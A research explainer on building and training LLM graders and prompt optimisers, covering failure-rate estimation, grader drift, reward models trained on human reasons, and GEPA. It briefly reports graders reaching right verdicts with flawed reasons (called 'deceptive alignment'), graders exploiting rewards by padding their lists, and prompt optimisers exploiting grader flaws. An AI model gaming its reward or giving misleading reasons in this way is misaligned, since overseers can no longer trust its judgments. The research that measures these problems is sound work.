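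In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this method reduced the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. A second version groups the outputs by the grader's confidence and makes a separate estimate for each group. It reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, with the largest gains when there were few labels. Mean squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so labelling about 10% more outputs would also reduce it by 9%. The first version is still helpful when an expert's time is expensive.

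The method accepts some bias in exchange for less random variation. If the grader's true error rate lies outside the range set for it, the estimate can stay wrong however many outputs the grader judges. When failures are rare, a wrong range for the false-alarm rate distorts the estimate most. Shen and colleagues use the same labels to set the ranges and to make the estimate, which worked in their tests but isn't covered by their theory. Both sets of outputs have to come from the same system, so the method doesn't solve the problem of using error rates measured on a different one.

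### Losing agreement over time

A grader's error rates can also change when users ask for new things or the product changes, even if the grader's prompt and model stay the same. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) tested whether repeated prompt optimisation can repair a grader when this happens.

They used human-rated conversations between shoppers and chatbots, in German and English. The grader scored 500 conversation turns one after another, and its error was the average difference between its score and the human score on a scale from 1 to 5. After turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, an optimiser could revise the grader's prompt using only the turns so far, so every turn was new to the grader when it was scored.

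Kleinkop and colleagues compared five optimisers, alone and in combination:

- GEPA has a model reflect on past mistakes and rewrite the prompt, and keeps versions that do well on different subsets of cases.
- SIMBA repeatedly adds either a rule or an example.
- Rubric Synthesis has a stronger model write 12 new rubrics and keeps the best, or the old one if none is better.
- Simulated annealing searches for a good set of examples by adding, removing or swapping one at a time.
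- The Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE) also searches for examples, but learns from earlier attempts which sets are promising.

After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of high and low human scores. The human standard stayed the same, so the change isn't criteria drift. The table shows how much the revised prompt reduced the grader's error compared with the original prompt, in one of the three kinds of stream. An arrow means one optimiser ran after another, and a negative figure means the revised prompt did worse.

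| Grader's model and optimiser | Just before the shift | Just after | After the next revision | End of the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, Rubric Synthesis (medium) | 58% | −12% | 11% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, GEPA → TPE | 51% | 21% | 26% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, SIMBA → Rubric Synthesis | 58% | 7% | 5% | 34% |
| Gemma 4, Rubric Synthesis (large) | 59% | −11% | 16% | 39% |
| Gemma 4, SIMBA (medium) | 59% | 31% | 46% | 51% |
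| Gemma 4, TPE (large) | 40% | 40% | 34% | 32% |

Across all three kinds of stream, the 12 set-ups tested were beating the original prompt again by the end, but most didn't get back to where they had been before the shift. Rewritten rubrics often did very well before the shift and then worsened the most. With Gemma 4, the average error of the large version of Rubric Synthesis rose from 0.34 to 1.04, while the examples chosen by TPE kept the error between 0.53 and 0.57 throughout. This resembles the Genie Code result, in which rules without examples often made graders worse on new notebooks. Kleinkop and colleagues think the rubrics may have become too specialised, but they didn't test this. Examples didn't always work better, since a smaller version of TPE was the weakest choice for GPT-5.4-nano.

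No optimiser was best for both models, and more optimisation often brought no improvement. The timing of revisions also mattered in a smaller test with GPT-5.4-nano, where the researchers started a revision whenever the recent average error passed a threshold. With Rubric Synthesis, the overall error was 0.53 on the fixed schedule, 0.47 with a sensitive trigger based on the last 20 turns, and 0.56 with a slower trigger based on the last 50. The sensitive trigger also did best with GEPA, but it needed more revisions, and the researchers tried it on only one kind of stream. They conclude that an optimiser or schedule that works in one setting may not work in another.

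All of these graders received a correct human score immediately after every turn, which a real team would almost never have. If a reviewer checks 20 random outputs a week and the team investigates whenever it sees four or more mismatches, a fall in the grader's agreement from 90% to 80% will trigger an investigation in only 59% of weeks. The same rule will raise a false alarm in 13% of weeks when agreement is still 90%. hamel.dev suggests reviewing 10 to 20 outputs a week with a focus on unusual ones, plus at least 100 fresh ones every two to four weeks. Reviewing unusual outputs helps the team find new problems, but the team needs a random sample to tell whether agreement has fallen.

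The feedback in PromptOps was also the average of three numerical ratings, with no written critiques. An optimiser had the score a reply deserved, such as 2.3 rather than 3.7, but not the reasons for it. With critiques that described what had changed, a grader might need fewer cases to recover, but this experiment didn't test that.

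## Training a grader on written reasons

A team with thousands of records can train the grader instead of only prompting it. Training changes the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its output). Most graders trained this way are generative reward models that compare two answers and pick one. The training program usually gives the model a reward of 1 if its choice matches the human preference and 0 if it doesn't, and ignores the reasons.

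### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A guess between two answers is right half the time, so a correct verdict is weak evidence of good reasons. Training only on verdicts rewards a correct judgment equally whether its reasons are good or bad. GRPO, a common training algorithm, has the model judge the same pair several times and reinforces the judgments that score above the group's average. Suppose six of eight judgments pick the right answer, and each earns a reward of 1 while the other two earn 0. The average is 0.75, and all six get the same reinforcement, even if three of them cite faults that don't exist. If all eight are right, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that pair, however much the reasons differ.

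*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' reasons with human ones to measure how often correct verdicts come with flawed reasons. Among correct verdicts, the reasons were flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small trained grader. On maths problems, correct answers almost never came from invalid working, because a number is much harder to guess than a choice between A and B.

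An example from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, shows what a bad reason looks like. A user asked for "powerful ads" for a product called Tips, with the message that playing in advance relieves stress and a "count limit" of 100. Answer A gave four slogans with hashtags, and answer B gave three labelled options. Human experts preferred B and had four reasons:

- A never names the product.
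- A uses hashtags, which don't suit an advertisement.
- A goes over 100 characters.
- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B, so both get full marks for the verdict. o3 gave three of the experts' four reasons, missing only the one about hashtags. o3-mini gave none of them. It praised B for its emoji, its clear labels and a heading that promised ads "Under 100 Characters", but didn't mention that A's first slogan is 119 characters long. Its reasons would have favoured B just as much if B's ads had also been too long.

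Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, the term usually describes a model that behaves well during training to hide different aims. This experiment doesn't test for hidden aims or show that o3-mini intended to deceive anyone. A model's written reasons also aren't a reliable account of how it reached its choice, so o3-mini may have chosen B for reasons it didn't list.

The pattern held across 1,000 comparisons, where o3-mini picked the right answer about as often as o3 but had almost 50% lower "rationale consistency", the share of the human reasons that a model's own reasons match. The best of the 19 models reached only about 40%. Humans gave 4.4 reasons per comparison on average, so even the best models matched fewer than two, although each could list five.

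### HelpSteer3, the main source of human reasons

Training a grader on human-written reasons takes far more reasons than one expert could write. Several teams use the same public dataset, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). It contains 40,476 comparisons of two answers to general, scientific, coding and non-English requests. Three to five people judged each pair and justified their choice in 10 to 50 words. People judging science questions needed a relevant degree, and those judging code had worked as software engineers. Annotators could search the web but not use language models.

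The annotators' agreement was 0.89, where 1 is perfect, but the team had kept only the three most similar judgments of each pair and discarded pairs where even those differed widely. Discarding an unusual judgment can also remove a valid reason that only one person noticed.

Hong and colleagues also found that about 35% of HelpSteer3's rows were exact duplicates once they had removed ties and non-English requests. Of the roughly 1,553 distinct cases left in the validation set, 918 (59%) also appeared in the training set, so a grader would be tested mostly on cases it had been trained on. They removed the duplicates before training, but results on HelpSteer3's own cases generally deserve more caution than results on other benchmarks.

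### Rewarding reasons that match

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* turns the human reasons into a reward in four steps:

1. A language model splits the annotators' comments into separate points. It keeps specific faults, merges duplicates, and drops vague remarks such as "Response 2 is better".
2. The grader lists its own reasons, most important first, and gives a verdict.
3. Another model matches the two lists. Each of the grader's reasons can match only one human reason, so a single broad complaint can't earn credit for several specific ones.
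4. The training program calculates the reward from the matches and the verdict.

The reward for the reasons is their average precision:

AP = (1/*H*) Σ *P*(*k*), summed over each rank *k* where the grader's reason matches

Here *H* is the number of human reasons, and *P*(*k*) is the share of the grader's first *k* reasons that match one of them. Suppose the humans gave four reasons, and the grader's first, third and fourth reasons match. Then *P*(1) is 1, *P*(3) is 2/3 and *P*(4) is 3/4, so the average precision is (1 + 0.667 + 0.75) / 4 ≈ 0.60. The program gives this as the reward if the grader's verdict is right, and 0 if it is wrong. If the grader had listed the three matching reasons first, the reward for a right verdict would have been 0.75. This trains the grader to start with the reasons that mattered to the humans.

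Multiplying by the verdict was necessary because when Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the grader gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives a grader 1 point for a right verdict, plus a bonus of up to 1 if its main reasons are similar enough to the human ones. A right verdict with useless reasons therefore still scores 1, whereas the average-precision rule would give it nothing. Two small graders did better on HelpSteer3's validation set with the bonus than with verdicts alone, though the duplicates make the size of that gain uncertain.

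Because human reasons are scarce, the same team trained a second model, MetaRM, on cases with human critiques to predict this reward, then used its predictions for cases that had only labels. They kept updating MetaRM because the grader wrote new kinds of reasons as it changed. The results were comparable to having human critiques for every case. This could help a company whose expert has explained only a fraction of its labels, although the experiments used general preference data.

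### What training on matched reasons changed

Wang and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 as graders on HelpSteer3, with and without the reward for reasons. They tested the graders on RM-Bench, where the better answer may be presented less attractively, and JudgeBench, which has harder questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and code.

| Grader | Trained on | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
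| Qwen3-14B | Verdicts | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdicts and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdicts | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdicts and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

The reasons helped both graders, and the gains on JudgeBench were large. The biggest gain was on code, where the larger grader went from 76.2% to 95.2%. Those percentages match 32 and 40 correct out of 42, so the gain may come from only eight more correct judgements. The larger grader didn't improve on maths in either benchmark.

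Training on verdicts alone made the grader's reasons worse. On HelpSteer3 cases, the grader matched 25% of the human reasons before training, 21% after training on verdicts alone, and 37% after training on both verdicts and reasons. On creative writing, which a different group of people had annotated, the figures were 23.9%, 16.8% and 25.3%. Adding reasons to the training mostly prevented a decline there, since the final figure is only 1.4 points above the untrained model's. The grader may have learned more about what HelpSteer3's annotators tend to mention than about how to find the important faults in any answer.

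Training on verdicts also raised the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other, from 18% to 62%. Adding the reward for reasons cut that share to 0.05%. The method explains some of that drop, because the human lists contained only faults and a grader that only praised answers had little to match. A product team that also writes critiques of good outputs would need to keep the positive points.

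Wang and colleagues also used the larger graders to train a writing model. On creative-writing prompts from the benchmark Arena Hard v2, the model's score rose from 41.1% to 62.0% with the verdict-trained grader and to 69.1% with the reason-trained one. On other difficult prompts, it rose from 12.6% to 19.1% and 21.2% respectively, but the confidence intervals of those two scores overlap. The researchers suggest that creative prompts often contain requirements, such as word limits, that a grader has to check. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the advertisement example.

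### A grader that learns from a better-informed copy

Hong and colleagues use HelpSteer3's reasons without matching lists. In their method, self-distillation, one model plays two roles. As the student, it sees the request and the two answers. As the teacher, it also sees the annotator's one- or two-sentence reason for preferring one of them. The student writes a judgment, and at each token (a word or part of a word) the program compares the probabilities the student gives to possible next tokens with those the teacher gives after the same text. It then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing this loss:

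*L* = (1/*T*) Σₜ Σᵥ *pₜ*(*v*) log( *pₜ*(*v*) / *qₜ*(*v*) )

*T* is the number of tokens in the judgment, *pₜ*(*v*) is the student's probability for token *v* at position *t*, and *qₜ*(*v*) is the teacher's. The inner sum, called the reverse KL divergence, is zero when the student's and teacher's probabilities are equal. It is large when the student gives high probability to a token to which the teacher gives low probability. The loss includes no separate reward for a correct verdict. The student learns the verdict because a teacher given the reasons B is better will usually choose B.

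Hong and colleagues analysed judgments about 1,000 tokens long. A reward for the verdict gives the model one number for the whole judgment, while the teacher provides a correction at every token. Much of the correction falls where the grader picks its criteria. Tokens that named a criterion, such as "originality", made up 0.4% of the text but 11.1% of the loss.

### Why discarding most of the corrections helped

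The method worked better when Hong and colleagues ignored 70% of the positions. To choose them, they measured how much the human reason changed the teacher's uncertainty:

Δ*H* = *H*(student) − *H*(teacher)

*H* is entropy, which is 0 bits when one token is certain and 2 bits when four tokens are equally likely. Suppose the student gives four criteria equal probability as the next word, and the human reason leads the teacher to give nearly all the probability to "correctness". The entropy falls from 2 bits to nearly 0, so Δ*H* is close to 2. If the student instead gives nearly all the probability to "originality", but a reason that mentions verifiable facts leads the teacher to divide it equally among "correctness", "error", "fidelity" and "accuracy", Δ*H* is close to −2.

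Hong and colleagues train only on the 30% of positions with the lowest Δ*H* and mask the rest. They think training on high-Δ*H* positions teaches the student to repeat one word, while training on low-Δ*H* positions teaches it that several related criteria might apply. Graders trained with the mask used a wider range of criteria than those trained without it, which gives this explanation some support.

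The larger grader, also based on Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaged 82.5% on two benchmarks with the mask, which drops the highest positions, and 80.2% without it. Dropping random positions gave 79.6%, and dropping the lowest gave 79.2%, so it mattered which positions were removed. The evidence from the smaller, 4-billion-parameter grader is weaker. Dropping the highest positions was still best, at 79.0%, but dropping the lowest also did slightly better than keeping every position (78.4% against 77.7%).

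### Where self-distillation helped

The table compares the larger grader's accuracy after ordinary verdict training and after self-distillation with the mask. RewardBench 2 is another collection of answers with known preferences.

| Category | Verdicts only | Self-distillation with mask | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (RM-Bench) | 74.1% | 80.5% | +6.5 |
| Factuality (RewardBench 2) | 71.8% | 79.2% | +7.4 |
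| Focus on the request (RewardBench 2) | 80.0% | 85.7% | +5.7 |
| Code (RM-Bench) | 79.7% | 80.1% | +0.4 |
| Maths (RM-Bench) | 95.6% | 95.6% | 0.0 |
| Maths (RewardBench 2) | 87.4% | 84.2% | −3.3 |
| Safety (RewardBench 2) | 92.4% | 88.4% | −4.0 |

Across both sizes of grader, with or without the mask, self-distillation gained 2 to 9 points on the first three categories, which Hong and colleagues call subjective. They include factuality because, they argue, the grader first has to decide that accuracy matters more than a persuasive style. In maths everyone knows the criterion, and the difficulty is checking the working, which a sentence such as "A has the right answer" doesn't teach a grader to do.

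Without the mask, the larger grader averaged no better overall than with verdict training (80.2% against 80.3%), because gains in some categories cancelled out losses in others. On this evidence, a team that mainly needs to catch unsafe answers or wrong calculations has little reason to switch from verdict training.

Hong and colleagues also tested whether the graders could pick good writing. For each creative prompt, another model wrote eight responses, and the grader chose one through a knockout tournament. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the winner with a reference response. Winners chosen by the verdict-trained grader beat the reference 55.6% of the time, compared with 61.2% for plain self-distillation and 63.2% for self-distillation with the mask. In this test, most of the gain came from the human reasons, and the mask added only two points. The writing model was not trained further.

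### Short human reasons or long generated rubrics

Human reasons are brief, so a detailed rubric might teach a grader more. Hong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write a rubric for every HelpSteer3 comparison, then repeated the self-distillation with the 4-billion-parameter grader using these rubrics. The rubrics were 7.7 times as long as the human reasons.

| Text shown to the teacher | Average without mask | Average with mask |
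|---|---|---|
| Human reasons | 77.7% | 79.0% |
| Generated rubrics | 75.6% | 77.7% |

Training on verdicts alone gave 76.1%, so without the mask the rubrics did slightly worse than no text. The two kinds of text performed about equally well on RM-Bench, but the rubrics did worse on RewardBench 2. Hong and colleagues suggest that people name what decided their verdict, while rubrics add criteria that had little to do with it. If so, reviewers helping to train a grader should name the deciding fault first.

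Hong and colleagues think collecting the human reasons takes almost no extra work, because annotators have to compare the answers anyway. But Scheurer and colleagues found that writing the reasons down still takes time.

The method can't help much when a reason is generic or doesn't identify the deciding criterion. Hong and colleagues also warn that self-distillation can cause hallucination and unstable training in models that reason at length before answering, a kind of model they didn't test.

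### Explanations written by a model

A team without written human reasons can have a strong model write explanations instead. *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges* (Ghari, Peters and colleagues, 2026) describes Exp-Eval, a system from Apple that does this. A large teacher model explains how well each output meets several criteria, which for a summary are accuracy, coherence and coverage. A small explainer model learns to imitate these explanations, and a second small model learns to predict the human rating from the output and its explanation.

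The explainer then gets further training, with this reward:

reward = log *P*(human rating | input, output, explanation)

If people rated a summary 2 out of 5, and an explanation raises the second model's predicted probability of a 2 from 20% to 50%, the reward rises from −1.61 to −0.69. The explainer therefore learns to write whatever helps the second model predict human ratings. The table shows the rank correlation between each version's ratings and the human ratings, where 1 means the same order.

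| Rating task | Teacher model | Trained on ratings alone | Imitated explanations | Rewarded explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of summaries | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Success in eliciting harmful answers | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Readers' ratings of books | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Quality of generated images | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

On two of the four tasks, imitating the teacher's explanations worked less well than training on ratings alone. The final version of Exp-Eval did best on all four without written human reasons, but it still depended on human ratings to select useful explanations.

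The reward doesn't depend on whether an explanation is true, so an invented flaw that makes the right rating more likely is rewarded as much as a real one. Ghari and colleagues had another model check whether the explanations were useful, and it accepted 85% to nearly 100% of them, depending on the task. But after the researchers replaced parts of the explanations with generic text, the model still accepted 68% of those about summaries and 85% of those about books. Its approval is therefore weak evidence of quality, and no people checked the explanations.

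A team that only needs accurate scores may not need written reasons. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) kept the model's weights fixed and trained 32 extra vectors to place before its input, using 9,615 chatbot replies that people had rated without giving reasons. This improved agreement with the human ratings for all four models on all three criteria (bias, toxicity and personalisation). Before training, some graders tended to score replies in the opposite direction from people. For toxicity, giving them the annotators' full guidelines fixed much of this without any training.

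### Checking the argument itself

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, object to using any reference explanation as the standard. A grader's reason can differ from the human one and still be valid, or resemble it and rest on a false claim. Their method, DeCert, checks three properties of the argument:

- **Soundness:** whether the answers support the grader's claims and each conclusion follows. A conclusion is only as sound as the weakest claim it depends on.
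- **Coverage:** whether the argument deals with the important differences, which another model lists without seeing the grader's judgment.
- **Decision support:** whether the verified conclusions are enough to justify the verdict, even if every unsettled criterion favours the other answer.

The overall score is the geometric mean (*S* × *C* × *D*)^(1/3), so a high score on one property can't make up for a zero on another. In one example, the question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Answer A is 6.62 hours, which is correct. Answer B is about five minutes, the result of dividing by 3,600 instead of multiplying. Two judgments favor A. The first identifies the error and scores 0.944 for soundness, 1 for coverage and 1 for decision support, or 0.98 overall. The second calls B's five minutes "factually correct" and prefers A for using the usual rounded speed of light.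 It scores 0.232, 0.5 and 1, or 0.49 overall.

A reward based only on the verdict would be the same for these judgments. DeCert trains the grader on them as a pair, with the first preferred. The grader can then learn from cases where all its sampled verdicts are right, which GRPO on verdicts alone can't do.

Sun and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter graders this way. Compared with training on verdicts from the same data, DeCert raised RM-Bench accuracy from 73.5% to 76.2% for Qwen3 and from 63.3% to 67.0% for Llama 3.1. It also raised a score for how well the model's reasons matched human ones from 0.21 before training to 0.26, although it never used the human reasons. When the researchers edited an answer to change an important fact, Llama's reasons reflected the change 89% of the time, up from 65%. This suggests that the reasons depend on the evidence, but Sun and colleagues caution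 that it doesn't prove the reasons describe how the model decided.

The coverage check is the weakest part. On 500 human-annotated cases, the model that lists the important differences found only 29% of the issues people had named. About 68% of the issues it listed weren't on the human lists. Some of those may be real faults that people missed, but this comparison can't show how many.

The decision-support score has a different problem, which is that it can give too little weight to a fatal error. For science and code questions, correctness counts for 40% of the decision and three other criteria for the rest. If a grader proves that an answer is wrong but ignores the other criteria, the method counts them all in that answer's favour. The margin is then 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, or a score of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. A reviewer like Carter would say that one fatal error is enough to reject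 the answer. A team using this method would need to let some faults override the weights.

### When the grader finds a reason the reviewer missed

Suppose Carter marks a query as bad for its missing grouping, and the grader also notices that the query covers the wrong dates. Carter overlooked this, so it isn't in the critique. Under the average-precision reward, a true but unlisted reason counts the same as a false one. In the earlier example, three matches at the top of the list earned 0.75. Inserting an unlisted reason in second place moves two matches down and cuts the reward to 0.60, while putting it last leaves the reward at 0.75.

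That is reasonable if the dates are a minor fault, because the grader should give more weight to what mattered to Carter. But if they are the more serious fault, the grader learns to play down the most important fault it found. We can't tell from the record which is true, because a reviewer who considered a fault and dismissed it may leave the same critique as one who never saw it. HelpSteer3's annotators could write at most 50 words, so many of their omissions probably mean very little. Matching can also reward a grader for repeating a reviewer's mistake.

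Human reasons are still useful as a reference for checking other critiques. In a small test, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared two ways of checking 49 critiques that its researchers had already marked as sound or flawed. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the researchers on 36 critiques when it judged them directly, and on 45 when it compared their main points with those of a human critique. The cheaper GPT-5 mini agreed on 24 and 42, respectively. Checking an argument without a human critique for comparison is evidently hard for a model, which is also a reason for caution about DeCert.

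The best training target depends on what the grader is for. A grader that applies one company's standard needs the reasons written by that company's expert, because they contain its local rules. A grader that looks for any defect should treat the human reasons as a minimum. One option is to reward it for finding those reasons and check whether any others it gives are true, without penalising the true ones. This check would be essential, because a reward based only on how many human reasons a grader finds encourages it to pad its list. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* rejected that reward partly because graders tended to exploit it.

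A team with one expert can also send the unmatched reasons back for review. If Carter agrees that the dates are wrong, the team adds the error to the critique, and the reason counts as a match from then on. If he disagrees, he can add a sentence explaining why, which gives the grader information that the original record lacked.

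## Rewriting prompts with the help of critiques

A team can also use its critiques to improve the product itself, by rewriting the prompt that led to the bad outputs. Most prompt optimisers that read feedback text repeat the same loop:

1. The program runs the current prompt on a few cases.
2. It collects a score and some feedback text for each output.
3. A language model (the rewriting model) diagnoses what went wrong and writes a new prompt.
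4. The program runs the new prompt and scores its outputs.
5. The program keeps the new prompt if the score has improved and otherwise rejects it.

The critiques affect only the diagnosis and the rewrite. The program keeps or rejects each change based on the score, so it can reject a change suggested by a good critique or keep one suggested by a bad critique.

### Where "textual gradients" came from

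*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this loop, called ProTeGi. It starts with a prompt for a classification task, such as spotting hate speech, and a set of labelled examples. It runs the prompt on 64 examples and shows the mistakes, four at a time, to a language model, which writes criticisms of the prompt. The model then edits the prompt to address each criticism and paraphrases the edited versions. ProTeGi tests a sample of these new prompts, keeps the best four for the next round, and stops after six rounds.

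Pryzant and colleagues call the criticisms "gradients". In ordinary training, a gradient is a list of numbers that shows how to change each of a model's weights to reduce its error. A criticism similarly suggests a direction for the next edit to a prompt.

With GPT-3.5 on four classification tasks, ProTeGi improved on the starting prompts by 15.3% on average. It beat a search that tried the same number of new wordings without criticisms by only 3.9%, so that search achieved roughly three-quarters of the gain.

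Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, extended the idea to systems with several steps. Suppose a prompt produces an answer and an evaluator criticises it. TextGrad first asks a model how the answer should change, then gives it that advice and asks how the prompt should change. This imitates the chain rule from calculus:

∂*L*/∂*p* = (∂*L*/∂*y*) × (∂*y*/∂*p*)

Here *L* is the error, *y* is the answer and *p* is whatever produced the answer. The multiplication gives an exact result with numbers, but with text, a model reads one piece of advice and writes another, and following the new advice may not improve the answer. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the text gradients as a metaphor.

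In one of the paper's examples, accuracy on a reasoning task rose from 77.8% to 91.9%. The new prompt told the model to list each item with its quantity, add up the quantities and double-check the total. These instructions are general advice about counting and contain no facts from any particular question.

### How GEPA works

GEPA, one of the optimisers that MLflow offers for adapting graders, can also rewrite a product's prompts. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, give the full procedure:

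1. The developer splits the training cases into a feedback set, which the rewriting model learns from, and a validation set, which GEPA uses only for scores. For several of the benchmarks, these had 150 and 300 cases, with a separate set held out for the final test.
2. The developer writes a feedback function that returns a score and some text for each output. The text might be an error message or a list of the requirements that the output missed.
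3. GEPA picks a prompt from its pool, which at first contains only the original, and runs it on three cases from the feedback set.
4. The rewriting model reads the prompt, the inputs and outputs, and the feedback, then writes a new prompt. Its instructions tell it to include "niche and domain specific factual information" and any general strategy that worked.
5. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same three cases and discards it unless its average score is higher.
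6. If the new prompt passes, GEPA scores it on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.
7. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the validation set.

If a system contains several prompts, GEPA rewrites them one at a time, in turn.

GEPA doesn't always build on the prompt with the highest average. Suppose three versions of Query Assistant's prompt give these results on four validation requests:

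| Request | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the last hour | Good | Good | Bad |
| Traces from one IP address | Good | Good | Bad |
| Average duration by endpoint | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Slowest trace | Bad | Bad | Good |

GEPA drops B because A does at least as well on every request and better on one. It then picks A with 75% probability and C with 25%, since A is best on three requests and C on one. C is poor overall, but it is the only prompt that handles "slowest trace", and a later rewrite might keep that ability while fixing the rest. An optimiser that always built on the best overall prompt would never return to C.

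Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four tasks with the model Qwen3 8B. With it, GEPA raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when GEPA always built on the best prompt and 5.1 when it kept the best four.

### One update with the "slowest trace" critique

Suppose GEPA draws three of Carter's records: "slowest trace", the IP-address request and the "per hour" request. The current prompt produces one good query and two bad ones, so it scores 1/3. After reading Carter's critiques, the rewriting model adds two lines to the prompt:

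- When the user asks for particular traces, group the results by `trace.trace_id`.
- When the user asks for a figure "per hour", cover at least 36,000 seconds.

GEPA then runs the three requests again and gets three new queries. Carter's labels apply to the old queries, so either Carter or a grader has to judge the new ones. If all three are good, the score rises to 3/3 and GEPA tests the new prompt on the validation set.

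The same critique could also lead to a bad rule, such as "always group by `trace.trace_id`". This rule would fix the "slowest trace" query and leave the IP-address query good, so it could easily pass the three-case test. But it would break every query that should return one overall figure.

Suppose the validation set has 200 requests and the current prompt gets 130 right. Of the two rules based on Carter's critique, the broad one might fix 8 requests and break 30, leaving 108 right, while the narrow one might fix 8 and break 1, leaving 137 right. GEPA would then return the prompt with the narrow rule because it scored higher.

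This safeguard depends on the validation set and the grader. If every validation request asked for a particular trace, the broad rule would do as well as the narrow one. A flawed grader can also give higher scores to prompts that exploit its flaws, which is the subject of *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026).

The test on three cases is only a rough filter. If every output had a 65% chance of being good regardless of the prompt, a rewrite would still beat the old prompt on three cases about a third of the time. *AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026) points out that a rewrite can pass this test without scoring higher on the full validation set.

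They also found that filling the whole batch with hard or repeatedly failed cases improved early prompts but didn't reliably improve the final one. Replacing at most one of the three cases, to target a known weakness, gave higher average validation scores than ordinary GEPA on six benchmarks. This is a reason for a team with Carter's records to show the rewriting model ordinary cases as well as failures.

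Human critiques also go out of date during the search. Once the prompt has a rule about grouping, the new query groups by trace, but the rewriting model would still receive Carter's critique, which describes a fault that no longer exists. The team can avoid this by restating the critique as a requirement, such as "a correct query groups by `trace.trace_id`", which remains true whatever the new query looks like. It can also have a grader write a new critique of each query, using Carter's as a guide.

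### Fixing some cases and breaking others

An average score can hide many changes in individual answers. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) counted how many test answers went from wrong to right, and from right to wrong, when GPT-5 rewrote the prompts of two smaller models. On a legal task with 49 test questions, GPT-4.1 mini's new prompt fixed seven answers and broke six, for a net gain of one. On a privacy task, the same model's new prompt fixed ten and broke none.

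Across 17 rewritten prompts, scores rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation cases but only 5.2 points on new test cases. In a separate check, Mitra and Mahmud gave the rewriting model the test cases as feedback, and accuracy reached 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when they withheld those cases.

Their optimiser also gives the rewriting model a list of the answers its last edit fixed and those it broke. In a small experiment on the legal task, this reduced the number of changed answers by about 40% on the cases used for feedback, but didn't improve test accuracy. Listing the broken cases is still useful to a developer, because some failures matter more than others. A new prompt that fixes ten clumsy replies and breaks two safety warnings is probably worse, even though its average score is higher.

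### GEPA's results

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, which trains the model's weights, and with MIPROv2, which searches for good instructions and examples. The table gives the test scores for Qwen3 8B.

| Benchmark | Task | Original prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Answer questions using several Wikipedia articles | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
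| IFBench | Follow precise rules about the form of an answer | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| HoVer | Find the documents needed to check a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| PUPA | Use an outside model without leaking personal data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
| AIME-2025 | Solve competition maths problems | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | Solve varied maths problems | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
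| Average | | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 |

GEPA beat GRPO on every benchmark except AIME-2025. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in the conference version that it led by 6 percentage points on average and by up to 19. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per benchmark, while GEPA used about 3,900 on average, most of which went to scoring prompts on the validation set. GRPO adjusted only a small set of added weights, but the gap was similar when it trained all the weights on a version of HoVer.

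GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2, while MIPROv2 raised it to 58.7 and TextGrad to 59.1. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9 points. Much of what GEPA found was therefore useful advice about the task rather than a trick that worked on only one model.

These results are good evidence that GEPA works, but weaker evidence that it works because of the feedback text. TextGrad received the same scores and, as far as its software allowed, the same feedback text, but gained only half as much. Changing how GEPA chose which prompt to build on also halved its gain, with the feedback unchanged. On PUPA, the text only broke the score down into its two parts, answer quality and leaked data, but GEPA still gained 11 points with Qwen3 8B. None of these comparisons removes the text while leaving the rest of GEPA the same.

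### Has anyone used human critiques?

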